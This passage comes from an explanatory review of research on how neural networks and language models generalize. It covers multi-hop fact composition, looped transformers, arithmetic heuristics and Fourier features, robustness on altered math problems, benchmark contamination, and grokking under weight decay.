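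Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores its facts. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers must look up the second fact. In a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly convert it into an output, so training on a single fact does little to make the upper layers store it. As evidence, the researchers found that a simple linear formula could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for single facts, but was much less accurate for two-step questions. The network's accuracy also improved substantially when they trained the upper layers on the missing facts in the form of internal vectors.

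The same failure occurs with ordinary English sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in two-step training text, in nine combinations of formats. With the best combination, a GPT-2 model answered 76% of two-step questions about such people correctly, even though its later fine-tuning had left them out. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy was 1% to 2% with every combination. Forgetting explains some of this, because with several combinations the models were also bad at recalling single facts about these people, but it can't explain all of it, because with the best combination they still recalled 82% of those facts.

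### Running the same layers more than once

If the second step fails because it can't access facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to run those layers again. A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, does this by feeding the output of a group of layers back in as their input, so any fact stored in those layers is available on every pass.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions whose two facts had each appeared only on their own in training. A four-layer transformer run once failed completely, while the same design run two or more times learned to answer them. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

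The looped network developed this ability in three stages. It first memorized its training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had already combined, and only much later managed facts it had never combined. This is a form of grokking with a second delay. A test that ended after the second stage would have shown near-perfect held-out accuracy, but it would not have distinguished a network that could still learn to combine new facts from one that could not.

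Zhang, Wang and colleagues also obtained large gains by running four layers twice, though this doesn't make a network equally good with every fact it knows. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact had not been combined with another in training, and 84% when this was true of both facts. With a more modern architecture based on Llama, the figures were 83% and 54%. On real facts written as English sentences, when neither fact had been combined with another in training, the first architecture scored 66% and the Llama-based one 62%.

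In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with two separate groups of 500 entities. All the two-step training questions came from the first group. For the second group, the training data included every individual fact but no combinations. A looped transformer scored 71.1% on new questions about the first group and only 8.3% on questions about the second, while an ordinary transformer scored close to zero on the second. The separation of entities is probably not the only reason for the low scores, because the training data also had only 2 two-step questions per fact in the first group, compared with 7.2 per combined fact in the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

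Fu and colleagues found that the first pass already worked, giving the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both groups. But the internal vector that held this result was quite different from the entity's embedding, the vector that represents the entity when it appears in a question. The second pass therefore received its input in an unfamiliar form. When the researchers replaced about half of the vector with the embedding of the most likely entity, accuracy approached 100% for both groups without further training.

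In this experiment, the network had stored the facts and could look them up, but it couldn't reliably use the result of one lookup as the input to another. With the correction built into the architecture, a new network reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups. In a version of the task written in English, it scored about 95% on the group whose facts it had never combined.

### Changing the data instead of the architecture

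An ordinary transformer can also learn to combine such facts if the training data are suitably formatted. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network without loops on every fact both with and without a filler token, which shifted the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. The network then answered two-step questions about facts it had never combined, and closed the gap completely in the main experiment, which used 200 entities.

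Three further runs showed which parts of the training data mattered:

- When only the uncombined facts appeared in the shifted format, the network failed on questions about them.
- When all the other facts but only some of the uncombined ones appeared in that format, it succeeded only partly.
- When the researchers removed all two-step training questions, it failed even on questions about the other facts.

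Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the two sets of facts. Facts from the two-step questions link the format to the second step of the computation, and the uncombined facts can then use the same link. Position alone was not enough to connect the two sets.

Karmim and colleagues suggest that a network must see an entity in combined examples before it can answer two-step questions about it. That held for all the formats they tried, but it is not a general requirement, because loops and the shifted format both avoid it. The successful methods make a fact available to the second step in a form that the step can use. The shifted format does this fact by fact, so it has to include every fact that might be needed, whereas a looped network can apply the same lookup to facts it has seen only on their own.

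### Longer chains of facts

Reuse can also help a network handle more steps than it was trained on, which is part of the wider problem of handling longer inputs. Kohli and colleagues trained looped transformers on chains of up to 12 facts, then tested them on longer chains. The networks did poorly when they ran the same number of passes as in training. With more passes at test time, a network trained with six passes could handle chains of up to 14 facts, and one trained with eight could handle up to 19.

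The margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the other answers grew with each pass up to a point and then shrank, an effect the researchers call overthinking. The margin's peak was lower for longer chains, which left less room for error. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

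## Partial rules in language models: arithmetic and altered test problems

The networks in the last section learned artificial tasks from data that researchers had designed, whereas language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where nobody chooses which sums appear. Nikankin and colleagues examined several language models from 2021 to 2024 and found that they did arithmetic mostly by combining a large number of heuristics, rather than by using a table of stored sums or a single general method.

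### Finding the neurons that matter

The researchers used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Llama3-8B handles each of these numbers, and the whole answer, as a single token, so it cannot write out intermediate steps. It still got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right.

They located the important components with a method called activation patching:

- They ran a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the output of every component.
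- They ran the original prompt again, but overwrote one component's output with the recorded one.
- They measured how much this lowered the probability of the original answer (158) and raised that of the other answer (38).

The model relied on only a few attention heads for arithmetic. Three of them, used for all four operations, copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs, the components that contain the neurons, did the rest of the computation at that position. The researchers could read the correct answer from the model's internal vectors only there, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

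They then patched single neurons in these later layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on an operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

### What the neurons detect

A neuron affects the answer in two ways. Its activity depends on the sum, and its output weights determine which numbers' logits it raises when it is active. By plotting each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, the researchers identified five kinds of heuristic:

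- **Range:** the neuron is active when the answer, or one of the numbers in the prompt, lies within a certain range.
- **Remainder:** it is active when one of these values leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** it is active when one of these values has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Equal numbers:** it is active when both numbers in the prompt are the same. In subtraction, such a neuron can promote the answer 0.
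- **Several results:** it promotes two to four unrelated answers. The researchers defined this kind only for division.

To label a neuron, they listed all the prompts that fit a heuristic and compared this list with an equally long list of the prompts on which the neuron had the most effect. If the lists overlapped by at least 60%, they labeled the neuron with that heuristic. This method labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

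### Combining heuristics to add 42 and 222

The paper gives four neurons as examples for addition. The sum 42 + 222 = 264 fits at least one label of each:

| Layer | What the neuron responds to | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | a first number from 0 to 50 | no clear pattern |
| 17 | a number that leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 | mostly numbers ending in 2 |
| 31 | an answer from 240 to 270 | 250 to 259 |
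| 31 | an answer ending in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363 and similar numbers |

The neurons in layers 16 and 17 each respond to a single number in the prompt, so they can't determine the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics, because they often supply information to later layers. The two neurons in layer 31 are direct heuristics, which promote possible answers.

The direct heuristics add to logits and do not rule anything out. Suppose each of the two neurons added one point to every answer that fits its label. Then 264 would get two points, while 164 and 250 would get one each. In the real model the boosts are uneven, and the range neuron gives larger boosts to 250 to 259, which are all wrong here, so other neurons have to outweigh it. The labels are also approximate, so a neuron may not be active for every sum that fits its label.

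Ablation supports this account. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on prompts that fit it fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The model still got many of the fitting prompts right because several unrelated heuristics supported each answer. Disabling neurons whose heuristics fit a particular prompt reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit.

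They expected the model to make mistakes when too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it answered incorrectly fit slightly more heuristic neurons than those it answered correctly. On the prompts it got wrong, these neurons together gave the correct answer a somewhat smaller boost. A later section looks at whether researchers can use such internal differences to predict errors.

The heuristics also developed differently from the delayed general rules in grokking. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, they appeared gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest point studied. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

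These results depend on categories that people chose, so a neuron without a label may respond to a pattern that nobody recognized. They also come from models that read each number as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues expect that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

### Representing numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found more regular structure in language-model addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly.

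For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, promoted even numbers. Together, the two kinds of components worked like a rough estimate combined with a check of the last digit.

A wave is a convenient way to describe a preference that repeats. A wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118. Its height at a number *n* is cos(2π(*n* − 108)/10). The table adds four such waves of equal size, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

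| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short waves separate 108 from its neighbors, but only the longest wave separates it from 118. No wave separates 108 from 8, so the model also needs some measure of overall size.

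Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both ingredients in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They described the internal vector for a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods in the table. They called this a helical representation because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and inserting a vector for the right one. The real vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine values raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from powers of *a* raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, but it worked less well for some other tasks, such as integer division.

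In their account of GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Small networks trained on modular addition learn a similar algorithm, which the next section covers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that this structure depended on pretraining, the initial training on general text. A model with the same architecture, trained on sums from scratch, had no such short waves and was less accurate. When they gave a new network the pretrained vectors for its input tokens, it reached perfect test accuracy, because pretraining on text had already produced a useful way to represent numbers.

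### Heuristics and waves compared

The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron whose response to the total repeats every 10 is most active for answers with a particular last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would label a digit pattern. A neuron with a long period is active over a range of answers. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the accounts differ.

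They do disagree about whether the model applies one computation to every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that it does, and suggest that the model combines the helices with a standard identity:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

This would work for any pair of numbers. But they couldn't isolate this step in the model, and they acknowledge that they don't know exactly how it builds the helix for the total. Many neurons might each approximate the result for only some pairs, which would be a set of heuristics applied to a regular representation. There is strong evidence for that representation but incomplete evidence that the model applies a general rule to it.

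The two studies also tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, and the model answered 80.5% of the sums correctly. Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts and numbers up to 300, and measured 23% accuracy. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so a mechanism found for numbers below 100 may not apply to larger ones.

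*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. The neuron-level results above all come from models released by 2024 that answered in a single step, so they do not show how newer models calculate when they write out their reasoning.

### Changing the details of known problems

Researchers can also look for partial rules from the outside, by changing details of a problem that should not affect how to solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with two extra conditions, which required more work, and versions with an irrelevant detail. These are some of their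 results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered their accuracy more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions might have been in the training data. They also hypothesized that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training rather than reasoning logically.

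The first column is a weak basis for comparison, however, because it comes from only 100 questions. On a test of that size, chance can easily move a score near 90% by about three points. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops they report are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. The scores with two extra conditions are also inconclusive, because those problems are harder and o1-preview still solved 94% of them.

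The irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant detail usually did not help.

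This looks like a heuristic that turns every quantity in a problem into a calculation. It works on ordinary school problems, which seldom include numbers the solver doesn't need. But some of the altered questions are more ambiguous. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might also assume the donation affects the answer.

### How newer models do on altered problems

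Some later models were far less sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 questions. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, o4-mini reached 97%, compared with 98% accuracy on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. These sentences may have been easier to ignore than the details that Mirzadeh and colleagues designed to look relevant in GSM-Symbolic.

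Stronger models also struggled with some of the questions that Golsefid rewrote to have no valid answer. All four models in the study usually noticed when essential information was missing. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. The prompt's request for a final number may have encouraged them to calculate, but they still usually noticed missing information.

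New names and numbers also cause smaller drops in score for newer models than they did for many of the 2024 models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic, and most lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost 1.3.

Singh and colleagues then rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and the calculation the same. A problem about an infection, for example, could become one about a spreading rumor. GPT-5's score fell by 2.6 points when they rewrote the original questions and by 7.6 when they rewrote the GSM-Symbolic versions. They had tried each rewritten problem on three other models and discarded many on which the three agreed, because such problems might be too easy. The results show that some rewrites are difficult, but this selection probably made the drops larger than an average rewrite would cause.

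Results on competition mathematics are mixed. According to *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of text change to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found frontier models largely resilient. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of altered olympiad-style problems on which frontier models lost accuracy, but these examples don't show how common such losses are.

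How a model learned to reason also seems to matter. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that distilled reasoning models, which learn from the written reasoning of other models, did much better than conventional language models on variations of a simple problem. The distilled models' accuracy still differed strongly between variations, even though the structure of the solution stayed the same.

### When test problems are in the training data

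Public tests and their solutions circulate online and can end up in a language model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The test examples are then no longer held out.

OpenAI gave contamination as one of two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in public software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the existing code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the substance of official fixes from short hints. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

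The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the exact function name "get_annotation".

These two problems make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the official fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. The test can then reward stored answers over programming skill. In its written reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not clearly call for, and it correctly named the software version that had introduced the setting. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how much of their total score came from recall.

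OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

Changing the numbers in a test problem helps to detect recall, because a stored answer is usually wrong for the new numbers. But it can't rule out a stored method, since a model may remember the steps for a particular word problem and apply them to the new numbers.

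### Proofs that were not there to recall

An unsolved problem avoids this difficulty because its solution cannot be in the training data. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture is a central statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

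Both statements were well known, and a model could have guessed that they were true, but it could not have recalled a proof of either. Neither a lookup table of existing proofs nor contamination can therefore explain these results.

It is harder to say whether the models combined known methods or found new ones, because every long proof contains many familiar steps that a model may have learned from other proofs. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. This is evidence that the proof does not simply rearrange existing arguments.

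But a new proof doesn't show how the system found it. The system might have applied general rules of reasoning, or it might have used many heuristics to suggest steps and rejected the steps that failed. In the second case, the proof could be correct even if the heuristics were often wrong.

Proving one theorem also doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule, which would have to work on every input. A model that proves a difficult theorem could still miscount kiwis when a problem mentions that some are small. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct however the model found it, but most answers people get from language models have no such check.

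## Why weight decay can favor a rule over stored answers

Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic are easier to study than language models, where nobody has fully isolated the computation behind even a simple sum. In some of these small networks, researchers have identified a general rule and tracked it as it replaced stored answers during training. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, often drives this change.

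### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters). Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to approach 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

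The loss on held-out pairs rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000. Anyone who stopped the run in that period would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Power and colleagues also compared changes to the training on a task that combines permutations of five objects. Weight decay helped most. The network needed less than half as much data with it as with most of the other changes. Pulling the parameters toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but less.

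### The periodic algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized the training pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. For addition modulo 5, for example, the numbers 0 to 4 can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with 0 at 0 degrees, 3 at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. The angles for 3 and 4 add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. The number at 144 degrees is 2, the correct answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5.

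The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For the inputs *a* and *b*, the computation has four steps:

- The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
- The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), using standard trigonometric identities.
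- For each possible answer *c*, the output layers compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer.
- The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit of *c*.

One frequency would technically be enough, but the margin would be tiny. Because 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the 113 numbers over 113 different points, only 3.2 degrees apart. The closest wrong answers therefore score 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The frequency determines which wrong answers are closest. They are 8 away from the correct answer with *k* = 14 and 35 away with *k* = 42.

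The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves had the same size, the correct answer would get a total of 5. The answer 8 too high nearly ties with the correct one at frequency 14, but its total would be only about 1.4.

A weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. The computation works for every pair, so it is a general rule in the strict sense.

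### What happens before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. The first is the training loss after removing the five frequencies from the logits, which shows how well the network can do without the rule. The second is the loss when only those frequencies remain, which shows how well the rule works alone. The two measures divide training into three phases:

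| Epochs | Change inside the network | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule grows, and answers to training pairs depend on it more and more | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers shrink away | Drops suddenly |

The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The network has learned most of the rule before the jump, but on unseen pairs its memorizing parts still add noise that hides the rule's effect.

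The sum of the squared parameters fell during the second phase and dropped sharply in the third, which suggested that weight decay was responsible. When Nanda and colleagues turned weight decay off, the network did not grok, and they found no sign of the rule forming. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, sometimes worked in place of weight decay.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why weight decay would have this effect. Training with weight decay minimizes the sum of two terms:

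loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖².

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p* over the training examples, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, and α sets the strength of weight decay.

Even at 100% training accuracy, larger logits lower the cross-entropy. If there are 113 possible answers and the correct one has a logit 5 points above each of the others, the cross-entropy is 0.56. Doubling all the logits widens the gap to 10 points and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.005. But larger logits usually require larger parameters, which increase the weight decay penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance.

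Suppose the network contains two circuits that both answer the training examples correctly, one by applying a rule and the other by storing answers. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. The cross-entropy depends only on the circuits' combined output, so if both give the same logits on the training examples, shifting some of that output from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one reduces the weight decay penalty without changing the cross-entropy. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

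How far the shift goes depends on how quickly the penalty grows with a circuit's output. Varma and colleagues model the squared norm of a circuit with output strength *w* as

*P*² · *w*^(2/κ),

where *P* is the circuit's norm when *w* is 1. The number κ describes how output grows with the parameters: multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by *c* multiplies its output by *c*^κ. In a simple network without biases, κ is the number of layers. They prove that if κ is 2 or more, the lowest loss gives the less efficient circuit no output at all. If κ is below 2, both circuits remain, but the more efficient one is stronger. For example, if κ = 1 and the circuits have *P*² values of 100 and 200, the first produces two thirds of the output.

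The rule's efficiency explains why the network ends up using it, but the delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that trained only the strengths of two ready-made circuits, one for the rule and one for the stored answers. When the rule was more efficient but slower to learn, held-out loss fell after a delay. The loss never fell when they made the rule less efficient than the stored answers, and it fell immediately when both circuits were equally quick to learn. They leave open why rules take longer to learn in real networks.

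### The critical dataset size

Stored answers become less efficient as their number grows. A network that relies on them has to change its parameters for nearly every new training example, so it needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. A rule already gives the right answer for the new example, so the norm it needs stays the same.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, at a given logit size, the rule costs 100 units of squared norm and each stored example costs 2 units:

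| Training examples | Cost of storing the answers | Cost of the rule | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 100 | stored answers |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | neither |
| 200 | 400 | 100 | rule |

The two weight penalties are equal at 50 examples, the critical dataset size in this illustration. With fewer examples, weight decay favors stored answers. In a real network, the penalty for stored answers need not rise in a straight line as examples are added, because the argument only requires that it rises.

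The strength of weight decay does not affect the crossing point. The loss multiplies both circuits' weight penalties by the same α, so doubling α doubles both and they remain equal at 50 examples. Stronger weight decay can make the change happen sooner, but any nonzero amount favors the same circuit.

### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They first measured the parameter norm that storing answers and using the rule each required. Networks trained on random labels could only store answers, while networks trained on large sets of correct sums produced nearly all their output with the periodic rule. To produce logits of a given size, the storing networks needed a larger norm as the number of training examples grew, but the rule-based networks did not. Results varied a lot between random starting points,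 and a few of the storing networks were more efficient than the rule-based ones.

The next prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they were perfect, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but these networks already had the right answer for every example in the subset. The only change was that, with so few examples, storing the answers took smaller weights than computing them with the rule.

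Accuracy fell sharply at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. The same was true for most of the nine other tasks tested. This is the most specific support for the theory, because one might easily expect a stronger penalty to protect the rule.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should incur about the same weight-decay penalty. In theory, one circuit could then take over completely, or the network could keep a mixture of both and generalize only partly. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, Varma and colleagues found at least six clear cases of partial generalization, which they call semi-grokking. In the example they show, held-out accuracy rose late in training and settled at 83%. In other runs, partial generalization was temporary. One network stayed at about 55% for ten million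 epochs before it reached 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

The critical size depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached about 70% held-out accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 examples. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is "oversimplified", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

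An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues also looks like a counterexample. Their networks never generalized on addition modulo 53 at the usual weight decay, but did when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such a small table is easy to store, so the network needs a stronger penalty to learn the rule. By the efficiency argument, a stronger penalty could not change which solution is favored, but it could make the network switch to the rule sooner. The runs with weaker decay may have been too short for the networks to generalize.

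### Grokking without weight decay

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents circuit efficiency as an explanation of grokking whose predictions have been confirmed. The main objection is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run on division modulo 97, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

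Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they conclude is incomplete but not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent, the method that updates the parameters, has its own tendency to favor efficient circuits. The speed of the change would then depend on the sum of this tendency and weight decay, which would explain why grokking becomes slower with less weight decay but doesn't disappear. The suggestion is reasonable, but they did not measure gradient descent's tendency, so it remains a conjecture.

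*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) lists several accounts that attribute grokking to causes other than weight decay. Thilak and colleagues attribute it to recurring instabilities in a common type of training algorithm, but Varma and colleagues respond that most of their own runs grokked without such instabilities. Prieto and colleagues studied networks that fail to grok without weight decay, and attribute the failure to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. If rounding errors also affected the run in which Nanda and colleagues turned weight decay off, that run is weaker evidence that the rule needs a penalty to form.

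In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking by the size of the parameters. As the parameter norm increases, training loss typically falls and then stays low, while held-out loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with a large norm can fit the training data right away, but it generalizes only after its norm has shrunk to where held-out loss is lowest. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues see no conflict between this explanation and their own theory, since a large starting norm could be one reason why a network is slow to learn a rule, but they doubt that it is the reason in modular arithmetic.

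It is also unclear how much the efficiency argument explains outside these tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, removing weight decay barely changed how well an image classifier generalized. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, and no sharp switch from one to another. The most efficient circuit also does not have to be the intended rule. A later section describes networks in which weight decay favored different rules at different depths.

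### A proof for ridge regression

Delayed generalization does not require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in other methods, including linear regression, which has no circuits that could compete. Xu and colleagues have since proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

The model calculates a fixed list of features for each input, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. It has more weights than training examples, so the examples cannot determine all of the weights. Training quickly adjusts the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the training examples. The other combinations start at random values that distort predictions for new inputs, and only weight decay removes these values.

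Suppose a model has two weights, one for each input feature, and the second feature is zero in every training example. The correct value of the second weight is 0, but it starts at a random value of 3. The training examples never change this weight, so without weight decay, predictions for new inputs with a second feature of 1 stay off by 3. Weight decay multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps.

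Xu and colleagues prove that, for this kind of model, the training error becomes small early, while the error on new inputs stays large long afterward but eventually becomes small too. This holds with high probability if there are enough examples, many more features than examples, and sufficiently weak weight decay. Halving the decay roughly doubles the delay. In experiments, a two-layer neural network responded similarly to changes in weight decay and other training settings.

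Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, cover a much broader class of networks, though with less exact results. They divide the error on new inputs into three parts, which come from the data, imperfect training, and how much the learned function oscillates. Generalization comes late when the training error shrinks before these oscillations die down. They give conditions for this, including that the network must stay close to the best fit for long enough.

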